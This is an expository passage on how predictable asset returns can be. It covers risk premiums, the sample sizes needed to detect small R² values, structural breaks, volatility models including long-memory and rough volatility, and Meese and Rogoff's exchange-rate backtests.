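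Trading does not remove a predictable risk premium, because anyone who collects it must bear the risk that other investors want to avoid. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict high returns in a recession without having found a mistake in prices.

Merton's estimates give a rough idea of how much predictability this could create. He fitted three models to US stock returns from July 1926 to June 1978, with the market's risk premium proportional to its variance, proportional to its volatility, or constant. In the variance model, the monthly premium had a standard deviation of 1.03%, compared with 5.88% for actual excess returns (returns above the risk-free rate). Squaring the ratio of these two figures gives about 3%, which is the share of the variance of returns that would have been predictable if the model were exactly right. The share is about 0.9% for the volatility model and zero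 for the constant model.

These figures are probably too high for ordinary times. Variance in 1930–34 averaged about five times the whole-sample average, and Merton warned that his variance estimates contained substantial errors, which would make the fitted premium vary more than the true one. The three models gave average premiums ranging from 8.3% to 12.0% a year, yet he doubted that 52 years of returns were enough to reject any of them.

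### Why some predictability must survive

If prices always reflected all information, nobody would earn anything by gathering it. Grossman and Stiglitz modeled this problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). In their model, a risky asset pays $\theta + \varepsilon$. Any trader can pay $c$ to learn $\theta$ in advance, but nobody can learn $\varepsilon$. Informed traders buy when $\theta$ is high, which raises the price, so traders who have not paid can learn something about $\theta$ from the price. They cannot infer $\theta$ exactly because the asset's supply also varies at random, and a high price might only mean that supply is low.

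As more traders pay for the information, others can infer more of it from the price, so paying gives less of an advantage. The number of informed traders settles where the advantage just covers the cost. Grossman and Stiglitz call this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium." Without random supply, there would be no stable outcome. Traders could infer all the information from the price, so nobody would pay for it. But if nobody paid, they could infer nothing from the price, and someone could gain by paying.

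Their equations also give the amount of predictability that remains. When some traders but not all are informed, the information explains this share of the variance that is left once the price is known:

$$1 - e^{-2ac}$$

where $a$ measures aversion to risk. Consider a trader who is moderately risk-averse, so that $a$ times her wealth is 2, and who can buy the information for 0.25% of her wealth. Then $ac$ is 0.005 and the remaining share is about 1%. Cheaper information lowers it. More random supply, perhaps surprisingly, leaves it unchanged, because the extra noise attracts just enough new informed traders to offset it.

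By this logic, any remaining predictability should come mostly from information that is expensive to obtain. Past closing prices cost almost nothing and fitting an ARIMA model to them takes seconds, so the model should find almost no predictability in them. The formula depends on normally distributed payoffs and a particular attitude to risk, and Grossman and Stiglitz could not prove their conclusions in general, but the argument that someone has to be paid for costly research does not depend on those details.

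### How long it takes to estimate an average return

Suppose that the expected return is constant, so that a forecaster needs only one number. The standard error of the estimate is the yearly volatility divided by the square root of the number of years:

$$\text{standard error of the mean} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

With annual volatility of 16% and 100 years of data, the standard error of the average annual return is 1.6 percentage points. If the measured average were 5% a year, the 95% range for the true average would be roughly 2% to 8%.

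More frequent data do not improve the estimate of the average return. Because log returns add up, their annual average over a century is the log of the last price minus the log of the first, divided by 100. The prices in between cancel out, so daily or hourly prices give the same estimate as the two endpoints.

Each additional observation improves the estimate of variance. Merton showed that when volatility is constant and returns are normally distributed, the standard error of the variance estimate is about $\sqrt{2/n}$ times the variance, where $n$ is the number of returns. One year of daily data gives an error of about 9% of the variance. For a share index with volatility of 16%, this is equivalent to an error of about 0.7 percentage points in volatility, whereas the standard error of the mean return from the same year is 16 points. Merton calculated that the error in the variance would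 be about 19 times larger with annual data than with daily data from the same period.

In practice, sampling more often eventually introduces its own errors. An index's closing value uses the last trade in each share, and some of those trades happened hours earlier, so news late in the day reaches part of the index only the next day. This makes daily index returns look positively autocorrelated. An ARIMA model would fit this pattern, but the pattern is of no use to a trader, who could not have traded at the old prices. Merton estimated that, from July 1962 to June 1978, uncorrected daily changes captured only about 59% of the market's true variance.

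The same arithmetic applies to judging an investment strategy. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that excess return. In Noguer i Alonso's formula, the number of years of data needed to detect a positive average excess return is about 7.85 divided by the square of the yearly Sharpe ratio. This assumes a 5% significance test that detects a true positive average 80% of the time. The formula gives 72 years for a ratio of 0.33, which is not far from the stock market's, and about eight years for a ratio of 1.

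The expected return is even harder to estimate if it changes over time. When Merton shortened one of his samples from sixteen years to thirteen by dropping 1962–65, his regression estimate of the premium per unit of variance fell by 76%. Because the data were so weak, it helped to add an assumption from economic theory, that the premium cannot be negative, which reduced the change to 25%.

Correlations between neighboring returns are easier to measure than average returns. The standard error of a daily autocorrelation is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so an autocorrelation of 0.05 would be twice its standard error after 1,600 trading days, or a little over six years. Frequent data help in measuring short-lived patterns like this, but they help much less with a risk premium that moves over several years, because thousands of daily returns may cover only a few of its rises and falls.

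### What a monthly R² of 0.5% means

No forecast, however good the model, can explain more than the predictable part of the return. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, express the ceiling as

$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\text{Var}(E_t[r_{t+1}])}{\text{Var}(r_{t+1})}$$

$R^2$ is closely related to the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the predictable part of a return divided by the variance of the unpredictable part, or $R^2/(1-R^2)$. When $R^2$ is small, the two are almost equal. If forecasts and returns are jointly normal, an $R^2$ of 1% means that each forecast provides about 0.007 bits of information about the return, compared with one bit for the result of a fair coin toss.

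Consider a predictor with a true monthly R² of 0.5%. Its correlation with the next month's return is the square root of that, about 0.07. The t-statistic, which is the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error, is on average about

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{nR^2}{1-R^2}}$$

after $n$ months. It takes about 800 months, or 67 years, to reach 2, the usual threshold for significance. Even then a genuine predictor would miss the threshold about half the time. Raising the chance of success to 80% takes about 130 years.

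The predictor barely improves forecasts of direction. If returns are normal with a mean of zero, the forecast has the right sign with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\sqrt{R^2})/\pi$, or 52.3% of the time. Distinguishing that from coin tossing takes about 2,000 months of data, because counting hits and misses ignores the size of each return.

The stock market also rises on average, which makes the hit rate even less useful. If returns were normally distributed, a forecast of a rise every month would be right about 55% of the time on Nau's figures for the S&P 500. Adding the predictor would improve this by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because it would seldom be strong enough to turn the forecast negative. A reported accuracy of 55% in predicting the market's monthly direction may therefore require no skill.

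Detecting predictability by comparing squared forecast errors takes more data than testing a coefficient. Suppose a forecaster knows the true relationship exactly and the benchmark forecast is the true average return. She still has about a 35% chance of a negative out-of-sample R² over ten years, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic would average 2 only after about 3,200 months, or 267 years. Campbell and Thompson also note in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier version of their 2008 paper, that a variable that genuinely predicts returns with a stable coefficient is quite likely to do poorly out of sample for an extended period.

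### The cost of estimating coefficients

Real forecasters do not know the true relationship. Every coefficient they estimate absorbs some noise from the fitting sample and carries it into the forecast. In an ordinary regression with $k$ coefficients and $n$ observations, this increases the squared error on new data by about $k/n$ of the error variance. The out-of-sample R² is therefore roughly

$$R^2_{OS} \approx R^2 - \frac{k}{n}$$

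The constant does not count toward $k$ here, because the historical average has to estimate it too.

Estimating one coefficient from 240 months of data lowers expected out-of-sample R² by about 0.42 percentage points. For a predictor with a true R² of 0.5%, that leaves only 0.08%, and with fewer than 200 months the expected out-of-sample R² is negative. Ten useless predictors would lower it by about 4 points, but would produce an R² of about 4% on the fitting sample because the model fits the noise there.

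Estimation error is the main reason that a model with more inputs can forecast returns worse even if every input contains some information. An eleventh predictor that adds 0.2% to the true R² needs 500 months of data to offset the error from estimating its coefficient. Forecasters can reduce this error by shrinking coefficients toward zero or restricting them in advance, but they lose some of the signal if the restrictions are wrong.

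### What a small R² is worth

An R² of 0.5% would be useless in most fields, but Campbell and Thompson explain why it matters to investors. Consider someone who can forecast the excess return on the market and adjusts her holding each month according to the forecast. If $S$ is the Sharpe ratio from simply holding the market and $S_*$ is the ratio she can achieve, their result is

$$S_*^2 = \frac{S^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

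All three quantities must refer to the same period. A yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.4 corresponds to a monthly ratio of $0.4/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.115, whose square is about 1.3%. A monthly R² of 0.5% is large compared with 1.3%. Using forecasts with that R² raises the yearly Sharpe ratio from 0.40 to 0.47 and, for an investor with a fixed tolerance for risk, increases the average excess return by about 38%. Part of that gain comes from taking more risk when the forecast is favorable.

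| True monthly R² | Direction right, if the mean is zero | Months for an average t-statistic of 2 | Yearly Sharpe ratio, from 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 52.3% | 800 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 53.2% | 400 | 0.53 |
| 2% | 54.5% | 200 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 57.2% | 76 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 64.8% | 16 | 1.79 |

The formula applies to an investor who knows the relationship, trades without costs and can borrow or sell short as needed. If she instead has to estimate one coefficient from 240 months of data, her R² drops from 0.5% to about 0.08%, and her Sharpe ratio is only about 0.41. The table can also be used to check published results. For example, a monthly R² of 5% for the market implies a strategy with more than twice the market's Sharpe ratio, before costs.

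### Could returns be much more predictable than they look?

Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) argue in *Limits To (Machine) Learning* that a model with thousands of coefficients can have a negative out-of-sample R² even when returns are quite predictable, so the usual conclusion from a negative R², that there is little to predict, is often wrong. They calculate how badly the model would have done if returns were pure noise, and attribute any improvement on that result to a real signal.

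They measure the damage from noise with the limits-to-learning gap, $L$. Many forecasting methods, including regression, use a weighted sum of past returns as the forecast. Each past return contains some noise, so the forecast does too, in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. $L$ is that sum, averaged over the test dates. For a historical average of $n$ returns, every weight is $1/n$, so $L = n \times 1/n^2 = 1/n$. For an ordinary regression, $L$ is about $k/n$, as in the rule above. The calculation uses only the predictors and the forecasting method, so $L$ is the same whatever is being forecast.

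The bound follows in two steps. If $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$ is the variance of the unpredictable part of returns, the model's average squared error is at least $(1+L)\sigma^2_\varepsilon$ in a large sample. Dividing by the average squared return and rearranging gives

$$R_*^2 \ge \frac{R^2_{OS} + L}{1 + L}$$

where $R_*^2$ is the R² of a forecaster who knows the true relationship. Suppose $L$ is 0.25. A model fitted to pure noise should have an out-of-sample R² of −25%, which gives a lower bound of zero. If the model actually scores −5%, the bound is 0.20/1.25, or 16%. The model is still worse than forecasting zero every month, but by less than noise alone would have made it.

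Chen and colleagues applied this to monthly US data, fitting on 1933–1989 and testing on 1990–2024. They built as many as 20,000 inputs from standard predictors, such as dividend yields and interest rates, by combining the predictors at random and passing each combination through a nonlinear function. They conclude that at least 20% of the variance of monthly market returns is predictable. After allowing for sampling error, the lower bound is 19% with one nonlinear function and 9% with another. The best forecasting models they tried predicted only 1% to 2% of the variance, and even those figures are inflated by choosing the best model after seeing the results.

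A known relationship that predicted monthly returns with an R² of 20% would be very valuable. By Campbell and Thompson's formula, it would allow a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.8, compared with 0.4 for the market. Such predictability is also hard to explain as a risk premium. On Nau's figures, the expected monthly return would average 0.57% with a standard deviation of about 1.9%, so if it were normally distributed, it would be negative in more than a third of months. This cannot happen in Merton's models, because risk-averse investors would not hold the whole market at an expected return below the risk-free rate. With an R² of 0.5%, the expected return would be negative in only about 3% of months.

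Chen and colleagues accept that the result challenges standard theories of asset prices. They argue that investors face the same limits as researchers and cannot trade away a pattern that nobody has enough data to learn. The high Sharpe ratio therefore does not refute the bound, but the 20% has no practical use until someone finds a model that captures it.

The statistical assumptions are a more serious weakness. The theorem requires errors that are independent and identically distributed, but the volatility of returns clearly changes over time. Even a small change can matter a great deal when $L$ is large. If $L$ is 1 and the errors in the fitting period have 20% less variance than those in the test period, pure noise gives an out-of-sample R² of −80%, and the formula implies that at least 10% of returns are predictable. To reduce this problem, Chen and colleagues divide each series by its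 volatility over the previous 36 months, cap extreme values and remove first-order autocorrelation. In their simulations, the bound with its margin for sampling error stayed below the true R², including when the noise followed a GARCH process.

The errors must also be independent of the predictors, including their later values. Here the predictors include past market returns and dividend yields, so an unexpected rise in the market changes the next month's predictors. The simulations reported in most detail did not test for this problem, because they drew new errors that could not affect the predictors. The published figures also use the highest bound found across models of different sizes. Choosing the highest of several 95% lower bounds favors those that are too high by chance, so the chosen bound no longer has 95% confidence.

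Results for the other series are mixed. The bound for the Treasury bill rate was 10%, and the best model achieved 10%. Across all fourteen series, the bounds from one of the nonlinear functions had a correlation of 0.80 with the best results, so $L$ seems to help identify what is predictable. But the bounds for the ratio of dividends to prices were 24% and 33%, and the best model reached only 2%. The evidence that returns themselves are 20% predictable is weak, and researchers dispute whether models this large can forecast them at all.

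Theory alone cannot settle how predictable returns are, or why. If a test found that returns were predictable, the cause could be traders' mistakes or changes over time in the premium that investors require. Nobody observes that premium, so the result would fit either explanation. The sample-size calculations also assume that a relationship stays the same for the decades it takes to measure, which can only be checked with data.

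## Statistical tests on past prices: shifting averages and changing volatility

In theory, price changes should be nearly unpredictable, and long records of past prices show how predictable they have been. Each statistical test checks for one kind of departure from a random walk, so the same price series can pass one test and fail another.

### Do prices return to a normal level?

A unit-root test checks whether a price tends to return to a fixed level or trend. It uses the regression that Hamilton rearranged in his R² example, here with $p_t$ for the log price:

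$$p_t - p_{t-1} = a + (b-1)\,p_{t-1} + e_t$$

If $b$ is 1, the level of the price has no effect on the next change, and the series is a random walk with drift $a$. If $b$ is below 1, high prices tend to fall and low prices tend to rise. The Dickey–Fuller test, the most common version, divides the estimate of $b-1$ by its standard error. Estimates of $b$ are too low on average when the series is a random walk, so the test uses a stricter threshold than usual. To reject a random walk at the 5% level, the statistic must be below about −2.9, or about −3.4 if the regression includes a time trend, as it should for share prices because they grow.

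Share indexes and exchange rates seldom produce a statistic that low, partly because prices are close to a random walk and partly because the test is weak. If a share index returned to a steady trend, closing half of any gap in five years, the monthly value of $b$ would be 0.9885. With twenty years of monthly data, the test would detect this return to trend barely more than 5% of the time, which is its rate of false alarms. An even chance of detection would require more than a century of data. If the trend changes slope once, the test can also fail to distinguish the series from a random walk.

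A price can have a unit root even if the direction of its next move is partly predictable. For example, if returns followed an AR(1) model with a coefficient of 0.3, they would be far more predictable than those of most assets, but the log price would still have a unit root. Detecting this kind of pattern requires testing the returns themselves.

### The variance-ratio test

If weekly returns are uncorrelated, the variance of two-week returns is twice the variance of weekly returns. If they are positively correlated, moves build on each other and the two-week variance is larger. Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, turned this into a test. For returns over $q$ weeks, the variance ratio is

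$$VR(q) = \frac{\text{Var}(q\text{-week return})}{q \times \text{Var}(\text{weekly return})} = 1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{q-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{q}\right)\rho_k$$

where $\rho_k$ is the autocorrelation at lag $k$. A random walk has a ratio of 1 at every $q$. At $q = 2$, the ratio is simply one plus the first autocorrelation. Volatility clustering alone leaves the ratio at 1, and Lo and MacKinlay adjusted their standard errors for it, so a rejection means that the returns themselves are correlated.

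Lo and MacKinlay applied the test to 1,216 weeks of US stock returns, from September 1962 to December 1985. For an index that gave every stock the same weight, the two-week ratio was 1.30, which means an autocorrelation of about 30%. Squaring that gives an R² of 9%, which is very large for weekly returns. The autocorrelation was 42% for a portfolio of the smallest fifth of stocks and 14% for the largest fifth. For an index weighted by company size, the evidence against a random walk was much weaker and came mainly from the first half of the period. When they used four-week returns instead, the test generally did not reject a random walk for either index.

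Some of this correlation could come from stale prices in stocks that trade infrequently. Lo and MacKinlay calculated that if 10% of stocks failed to trade on a typical day, the weekly index autocorrelation would be only 2.1%. Even if 50% failed to trade, which is unrealistic, it would be 17%, so stale prices could not account for the whole 30%.

Among 625 individual stocks with complete records, the average autocorrelation was −3%, too small to count as evidence against a random walk. The index could behave differently from its stocks because the autocovariance of an equally weighted index is an average over every pair of stocks, including each stock paired with itself. With 625 stocks, 99.8% of the pairs match one stock's return with a different stock's return a week later. The index was therefore predictable mainly because some stocks moved after others, a pattern that an ARIMA model fitted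 to one stock at a time would have missed.

The size of the effect in those decades is a poor guide to its size in later markets. Yilmaz (2004), in *Market Liquidity, Capitalization and the Random Walk Behavior of Stock Prices*, ran variance-ratio tests on moving windows of weekly data up to September 2003. For most of that time, returns were less autocorrelated when companies were larger and their shares easier to trade, and prices moved closer to a random walk as size and liquidity increased.

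### Patterns common to many markets

Cont (2001), in *Empirical properties of asset returns*, drew up a list of eleven "stylized facts," which are patterns that recur across many assets and periods. Two later studies checked the whole list on new data. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets*, used every trade in the thirty stocks of the Dow Jones Industrial Average over 103 days in 2018 and 2019, and found support for eight of the eleven. Safari, Janisch and Lehéricy (2025), in *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years*, used commodities, bonds, currencies, share indexes and two cryptocurrencies, with some monthly records going back to 1871, and found support for seven. Five of the facts matter most for forecasting:

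| Pattern | Dow stocks within the day, 2018–19 | Many markets, from 1871 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns have almost no autocorrelation | Yes, beyond about eight minutes | Yes, except in cryptocurrencies |
| The sizes of returns stay correlated for a long time | Yes | Yes |
| Extreme returns are more common than in a normal distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Returns over longer periods look more normal | Yes | Probably |
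| Volatility is higher after price falls | No | In many assets, but not all |

The exception in the first row is of little use to traders. In the Dow data, returns from one trade to the next had an autocorrelation between −0.35 and −0.5. Buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive, so the recorded price bounces between two levels even when the stock's value has not changed. Anyone trading on the bounce would have to pay the difference between those levels.

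Changing volatility explains much of the result in the third row. The kurtosis of one-minute returns exceeded the normal distribution's value of 3 by at least 10 in every stock and by more than 1,000 in some. When Ratliff-Crain and colleagues divided returns by each day's volatility and by the usual pattern of volatility within the day, the average excess fell below 1 for returns measured over 15 minutes or longer.

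The effect in the last row, often called the leverage effect, is less universal than GJR and EGARCH models might suggest. *More stylized facts of financial markets* (2001) reported that stock volatility tends to increase when prices drop, but in the Dow data the sign of the relation varied from stock to stock. Glosten and colleagues found the asymmetry in monthly returns and Nelson found it in daily ones, so it may not appear in minute-to-minute returns. Five months is also a short sample for measuring it.

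### Breaks in the average and in prediction models

Taking differences of log prices removes the random walk, but it does not make the returns stationary. A return can be written as

$$r_t = \mu_t + \sigma_t z_t$$

and differencing leaves any changes in the mean $\mu_t$ or the volatility $\sigma_t$ in place. Differencing again does not help. It would reduce a lasting shift in the mean to a single spike, but it would also double the variance of the noise.

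A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters of the process that generates the data. To test for a break at a known date, a statistician fits the model separately before and after that date and checks whether the coefficients differ by more than chance would explain. If the date is unknown, the statistician repeats the calculation for every plausible date and takes the largest result. The threshold for declaring a break must then be higher, because the largest of many results is often high by chance. For one coefficient, the threshold rises from about 3.8 to about 8.7.

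Rapach and Wohar (2006) ran such tests on regressions that each used one of eight financial variables to predict quarterly postwar US stock returns. For the S&P 500, they found strong evidence of breaks in five regressions and some evidence in the other three. Paye and Timmermann (2006) found unstable coefficients in most of the countries they examined, with breaks at different times in different countries. In most of the international indexes, returns appeared less predictable after the latest break.

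Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh (2008) traced much of the instability to the predictors themselves. One of the best-known is the ratio of dividends to share prices. High returns tend to follow when it is above its average. If the normal ratio falls from 4% to 2% because companies start buying back shares instead of paying dividends, a forecaster who still treats 4% as normal will conclude that shares are expensive and predict poor returns for years. After Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh adjusted the ratio for shifts in its average, its relation to later returns was significant and stable over the whole sample. But the adjustment was hard to use in real time, mainly because a forecaster could not estimate the size of a new shift soon after it happened.

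In *Robust Stock Index Return Predictions Using Deep Learning*, Jagannathan, Liao and Neuhierl list new technology, tax changes and wider participation in the stock market as possible causes of such instability. They also cite research suggesting that a forecasting model works only for short periods, because competition eventually removes the pattern it relies on. If so, successful forecasting would itself normally lead to breaks.

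### How much history to use

A forecaster who suspects a break must decide how much old data to keep. A short estimation window gives noisy estimates, while a long one mixes data from before and after the break.

Suppose that the average monthly return falls once, from 0.9% to 0.3%, and that monthly volatility is 4.2%. Now, $k$ months later, a forecaster estimates the average from the last $n$ months. If the window reaches back to the shift or beyond it, the mean squared error of the estimate is

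$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \delta^2\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the shift, here 0.6 percentage points. The first term is noise, which falls as the window gets longer. The second is bias from the months before the shift, which rises. Five years after the shift, the errors in percentage points are:

| Window | Bias | Noise (standard error) | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
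| 1 year | 0 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 5 years | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 8 years 4 months | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 20 years | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 50 years | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The best window is more than three years longer than the time since the shift, even though the forecaster knows that the extra months reflect the old average. In the first two years after the shift, using all the available data works best. A forecast of zero, which uses no data, would miss the new average by 0.3 points and beat every window in the table.

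In practice, the forecaster does not know that the shift happened. Even if she had a long earlier record and knew the date, a test statistic for this shift would take about 16 years to reach 2 on average. If she had to search for the date, she would need about 35 years.

A shift in volatility is detectable much sooner than a shift in the average return. If daily volatility rises from 1% to 1.5%, the variance rises from 1 to 2.25. With 22 trading days of normally distributed returns, about a month, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 0.30 at the old level, so the increase is about four standard errors. Fat tails make the estimate less precise, but a volatility forecaster can still use a much shorter window than a return forecaster.

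Data on many stocks can partly replace a long history. Jagannathan and colleagues train a separate neural network on the whole cross-section of stocks in each period, so their estimates of the common factors behind stock prices do not require relationships to stay fixed for decades. They still need a long time series for the last step, which is to regress the market's return on those factors.

### Volatility as a hidden process

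Unlike GARCH, a stochastic volatility model gives the hidden volatility random shocks of its own. A simple daily version is

$$r_t = e^{h_t/2} z_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = m + \phi\,(h_t - m) + \tau\,\eta_{t+1}$$

where $h_t$ is the logarithm of the variance and $m$ is its long-run mean. The coefficient $\phi$ sets how slowly $h_t$ returns to that mean, $z_t$ and $\eta_t$ are random shocks with variance one, and $\tau$ is the size of the volatility shocks. If $z_t$ and the next volatility shock $\eta_{t+1}$ are negatively correlated, volatility tends to rise after prices fall.

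In a GARCH model, only a large return can raise the variance forecast, whereas in a stochastic volatility model, volatility can rise on a day when the price barely moves. A forecaster using the second model cannot be sure even of today's volatility, since a 4% fall might mean that volatility is high or might be a rare shock on a calm day. She has to use earlier returns to judge how likely each explanation is. Even if she knew today's volatility exactly, tomorrow's would remain uncertain. With $\tau = 0.2$ and normal shocks, tomorrow's volatility would be within about 10% of her central forecast on two days out of three.

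This flexibility makes stochastic volatility models harder to estimate. GARCH gives one variance for each day, so a computer can directly calculate how well a set of coefficients fits the data. For a stochastic volatility model, it must average over all the paths the hidden volatility could have taken, usually by simulating many of them.

### Persistent volatility or unmodeled breaks?

GARCH models fitted to stock returns usually give a persistence (α + β) very close to 1, as Cont (2005) notes in *Volatility Clustering in Financial Markets*. But a model that does not account for breaks can produce such a value even when shocks do not last at all.

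Suppose the daily variance is 1 for ten years and then 4 for ten years, with normal returns and no volatility clustering within either decade. Anyone who knows which decade it is learns nothing more about today's volatility from yesterday's return. Over the full twenty years, however, the squared returns have an autocorrelation of about 0.12 at a lag of one day and 0.11 at 100 days, because large returns are concentrated in the second decade. A GARCH model with a fixed long-run variance can fit such slow decay only if α + β is close to 1.

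Lamoureux and Lastrapes (1990) tested this explanation on daily stock returns. When they allowed the constant in the GARCH equation to differ between parts of the sample, the estimated persistence fell. Mikosch and Stărică (2004) argued that non-stationarity could also create the appearance of very long-lasting dependence in volatility. When Safari and colleagues tried to fit GARCH models to their longest series, a unit-root test indicated that volatility was not stationary over the full period, so they fitted the models to shorter segments.

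The rival explanation is long memory, which means that the autocorrelation of volatility falls as a power of the lag, so slowly that its sum over all lags is infinite. Cont's list of stylized facts gives the autocorrelation of absolute returns as roughly proportional to $k^{-\beta}$ at lag $k$, with β between 0.2 and 0.4. (This β is unrelated to the GARCH coefficient.) Safari and colleagues' average estimates were 0.38 for monthly data, 0.45 for daily data and 0.33 for one-minute data in traditional markets. A GARCH(1,1) autocorrelation falls by a constant percentage per day, which is a very different shape:

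| Lag in days | Power law with β = 0.3 | GARCH with persistence 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 250 | 0.19 | 0.007 |

Both columns show autocorrelation relative to its value at one day. After a year, the power law gives about a fifth of that value, while GARCH gives almost zero.

Cont accepts that breaks can imitate long memory but doubts that they explain all of it. Similar slow decay appears in many kinds of asset and in many periods, and he thinks unrelated breaks are highly unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. He also points out that both explanations can be true. But the statistical evidence for long memory is unreliable, because sample autocorrelations can be badly wrong when returns have fat tails, and a mixture of several ordinary decay rates can look like a power law.

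Regime-switching models fall between these explanations. They let volatility move back and forth between levels, such as calm and turbulent, instead of changing once. Suppose a calm market has a 99% chance each day of staying calm, and a turbulent market has a 97% chance of staying turbulent. Calm periods then last 100 days on average and turbulent ones 33 days, and the autocorrelation of variance still decays exponentially, by 4% a day. Cont explains that a switching model can produce long memory only if some regimes last extremely long.

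The explanations lead to different forecasts, especially over longer horizons. In the earlier GARCH example, with a persistence of 0.98, the volatility forecast for 22 days after a 4% fall was 1.34%. If breaks had inflated the persistence estimate and the true value were 0.90, the forecast would be 1.06%. But after a real break to higher volatility, the high estimate helps, because a model with persistence near 1 returns slowly to a long-run level that is out of date.

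### Rough volatility

Newer research studies how volatility moves over a few days, where breaks matter less. *Volatility is rough* (Gatheral, Jaisson and Rosenbaum, 2014) measured how the typical change in log volatility grows with the time between observations. In its model, fractional Brownian motion, the typical change over $\Delta$ days is proportional to $\Delta^H$, where $H$ is the Hurst exponent. An ordinary random walk has $H = 0.5$. A lower value means that increases tend to be followed by decreases, which makes the path more jagged, or "rough."

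Their estimates of $H$ were 0.125 for futures on the German DAX index, 0.082 for German government bond futures, 0.142 for the S&P 500 and 0.139 for the NASDAQ index. With $H = 0.14$, the typical change in log volatility over 1,250 days, or about five years, is 2.7 times the change over one day, compared with 35 times for an ordinary random walk.

These results also added to the dispute over long memory. Gatheral and colleagues simulated a rough volatility model that has no long memory in the power-law sense and applied two standard procedures for detecting it. Both wrongly indicated long memory, and the results closely matched those from the real S&P 500 data.

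The main objection is that measurement error can make volatility look rough when it isn't. Researchers usually estimate each day's volatility with realized volatility, which adds up squared returns over short intervals within the day. If today's estimate is too high by chance, tomorrow's will probably be lower, and this looks like the reversal that defines roughness. If true log volatility followed an ordinary random walk with daily steps of 5%, and each day's estimate had an independent error of 15%, comparing changes over one day and thirty days would give an apparent $H$ of about 0.14 instead of 0.5. Independent errors are not a complete explanation, because they would make the apparent $H$ rise with the interval, whereas Gatheral and colleagues found nearly the same value at every interval.

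In *Rough volatility*, Cont and Das (2022) examined the problem with more realistic simulations. In one set with a true $H$ of 0.5, the estimates averaged 0.557 from true volatility and 0.137 from realized volatility. In another set, the estimates from realized volatility were below 0.3 whatever the true $H$ was. Their estimates for the S&P 500 ranged from 0.05 to 0.25, so ordinary volatility could also have produced them.

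Mouti (2023), in *Rough volatility*, estimated volatility from price ranges, such as the gap between a day's high and low, to avoid the noise in prices a few minutes apart. The resulting estimate of $H$ was even lower, below 0.1. Estimation error alone could still make $H$ look lower, because one day's range measures volatility less precisely than a full day of five-minute returns. *Roughness Signature Functions* (2024) found that volatility looked smoother when measured from option prices than from returns, although both measures have errors that could bias the comparison.

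The strongest evidence for roughness comes from a test designed to allow for these errors. Chong and Todorov (2024), in *A nonparametric test for rough volatility*, estimate volatility in separate blocks of intraday data and check whether successive changes tend to reverse. They prove that estimation errors, price jumps and trading noise do not distort the test in large samples. They found evidence of rough volatility in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. They also stress that roughness concerns only short intervals, so volatility can be rough from hour to hour and still have long memory over months.

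### Significant patterns and usable forecasts

All these tests use the complete record, which no forecaster had at the time. Lo and MacKinlay's weekly returns ran from one Wednesday's closing price to the next. To earn the predicted return, a trader would have had to buy at the same closing price she needed for the forecast. For the largest fifth of stocks, an autocorrelation of 14% predicts an extra gain of about 0.28% after a week in which the portfolio rose 2%. That gain would have had to cover the cost of buying more than 400 stocks and selling them a week later.

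Researchers also use hindsight when they choose what to test. If they run independent tests on twenty useless predictors, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Rapach and Wohar chose their eight variables because earlier studies had found that they predicted returns, often in much of the same data. A significance test on those data cannot fully correct for this selection, because nobody knows how many other variables researchers tried and discarded.

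## Backtests of return forecasts from linear models

A backtest removes part of this hindsight, because each forecast uses only data from before the date it predicts. The best-known backtests of return forecasts concern exchange rates and the return on the whole stock market. In both, regressions on economic variables have usually been less accurate than a forecast that ignores those variables.

### Economic models against a random walk

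Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, compared the leading exchange-rate models of the time with a random walk without drift, which always forecasts no change. They used monthly data from March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, to June 1981. The data covered the dollar's rates against the German mark, British pound and Japanese yen, and a trade-weighted average of its rates against many currencies. The rolling evaluation began in November 1976, with forecasts for one to twelve months ahead.

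The models explained an exchange rate by differences between two countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation. One of them added trade balances. A forecaster using such a model would normally have to forecast those inputs too, but Meese and Rogoff gave the models the actual future values. The models still lost. These are the typical errors (root mean squared errors) from a version that uses price levels in place of money supplies:

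| Exchange rate | Months ahead | Random walk | Three economic models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 1 | 3.2% | 3.3% to 3.8% |
| Dollar/mark | 12 | 13.0% | 15.3% to 17.5% |
| Dollar/yen | 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% to 4.4% |
| Dollar/yen | 12 | 18.3% | 20.6% to 21.8% |
| Dollar/pound | 1 | 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.9% |
| Dollar/pound | 12 | 10.0% | 12.3% to 14.8% |

For the mark at a twelve-month horizon, even the best of the three models had an out-of-sample R² of −38% against the random walk. A few of the many variants tested did slightly better than the random walk for one currency or one horizon, but none did so consistently. The random walk also forecast poorly, with a typical error of 18% for the yen over a year.

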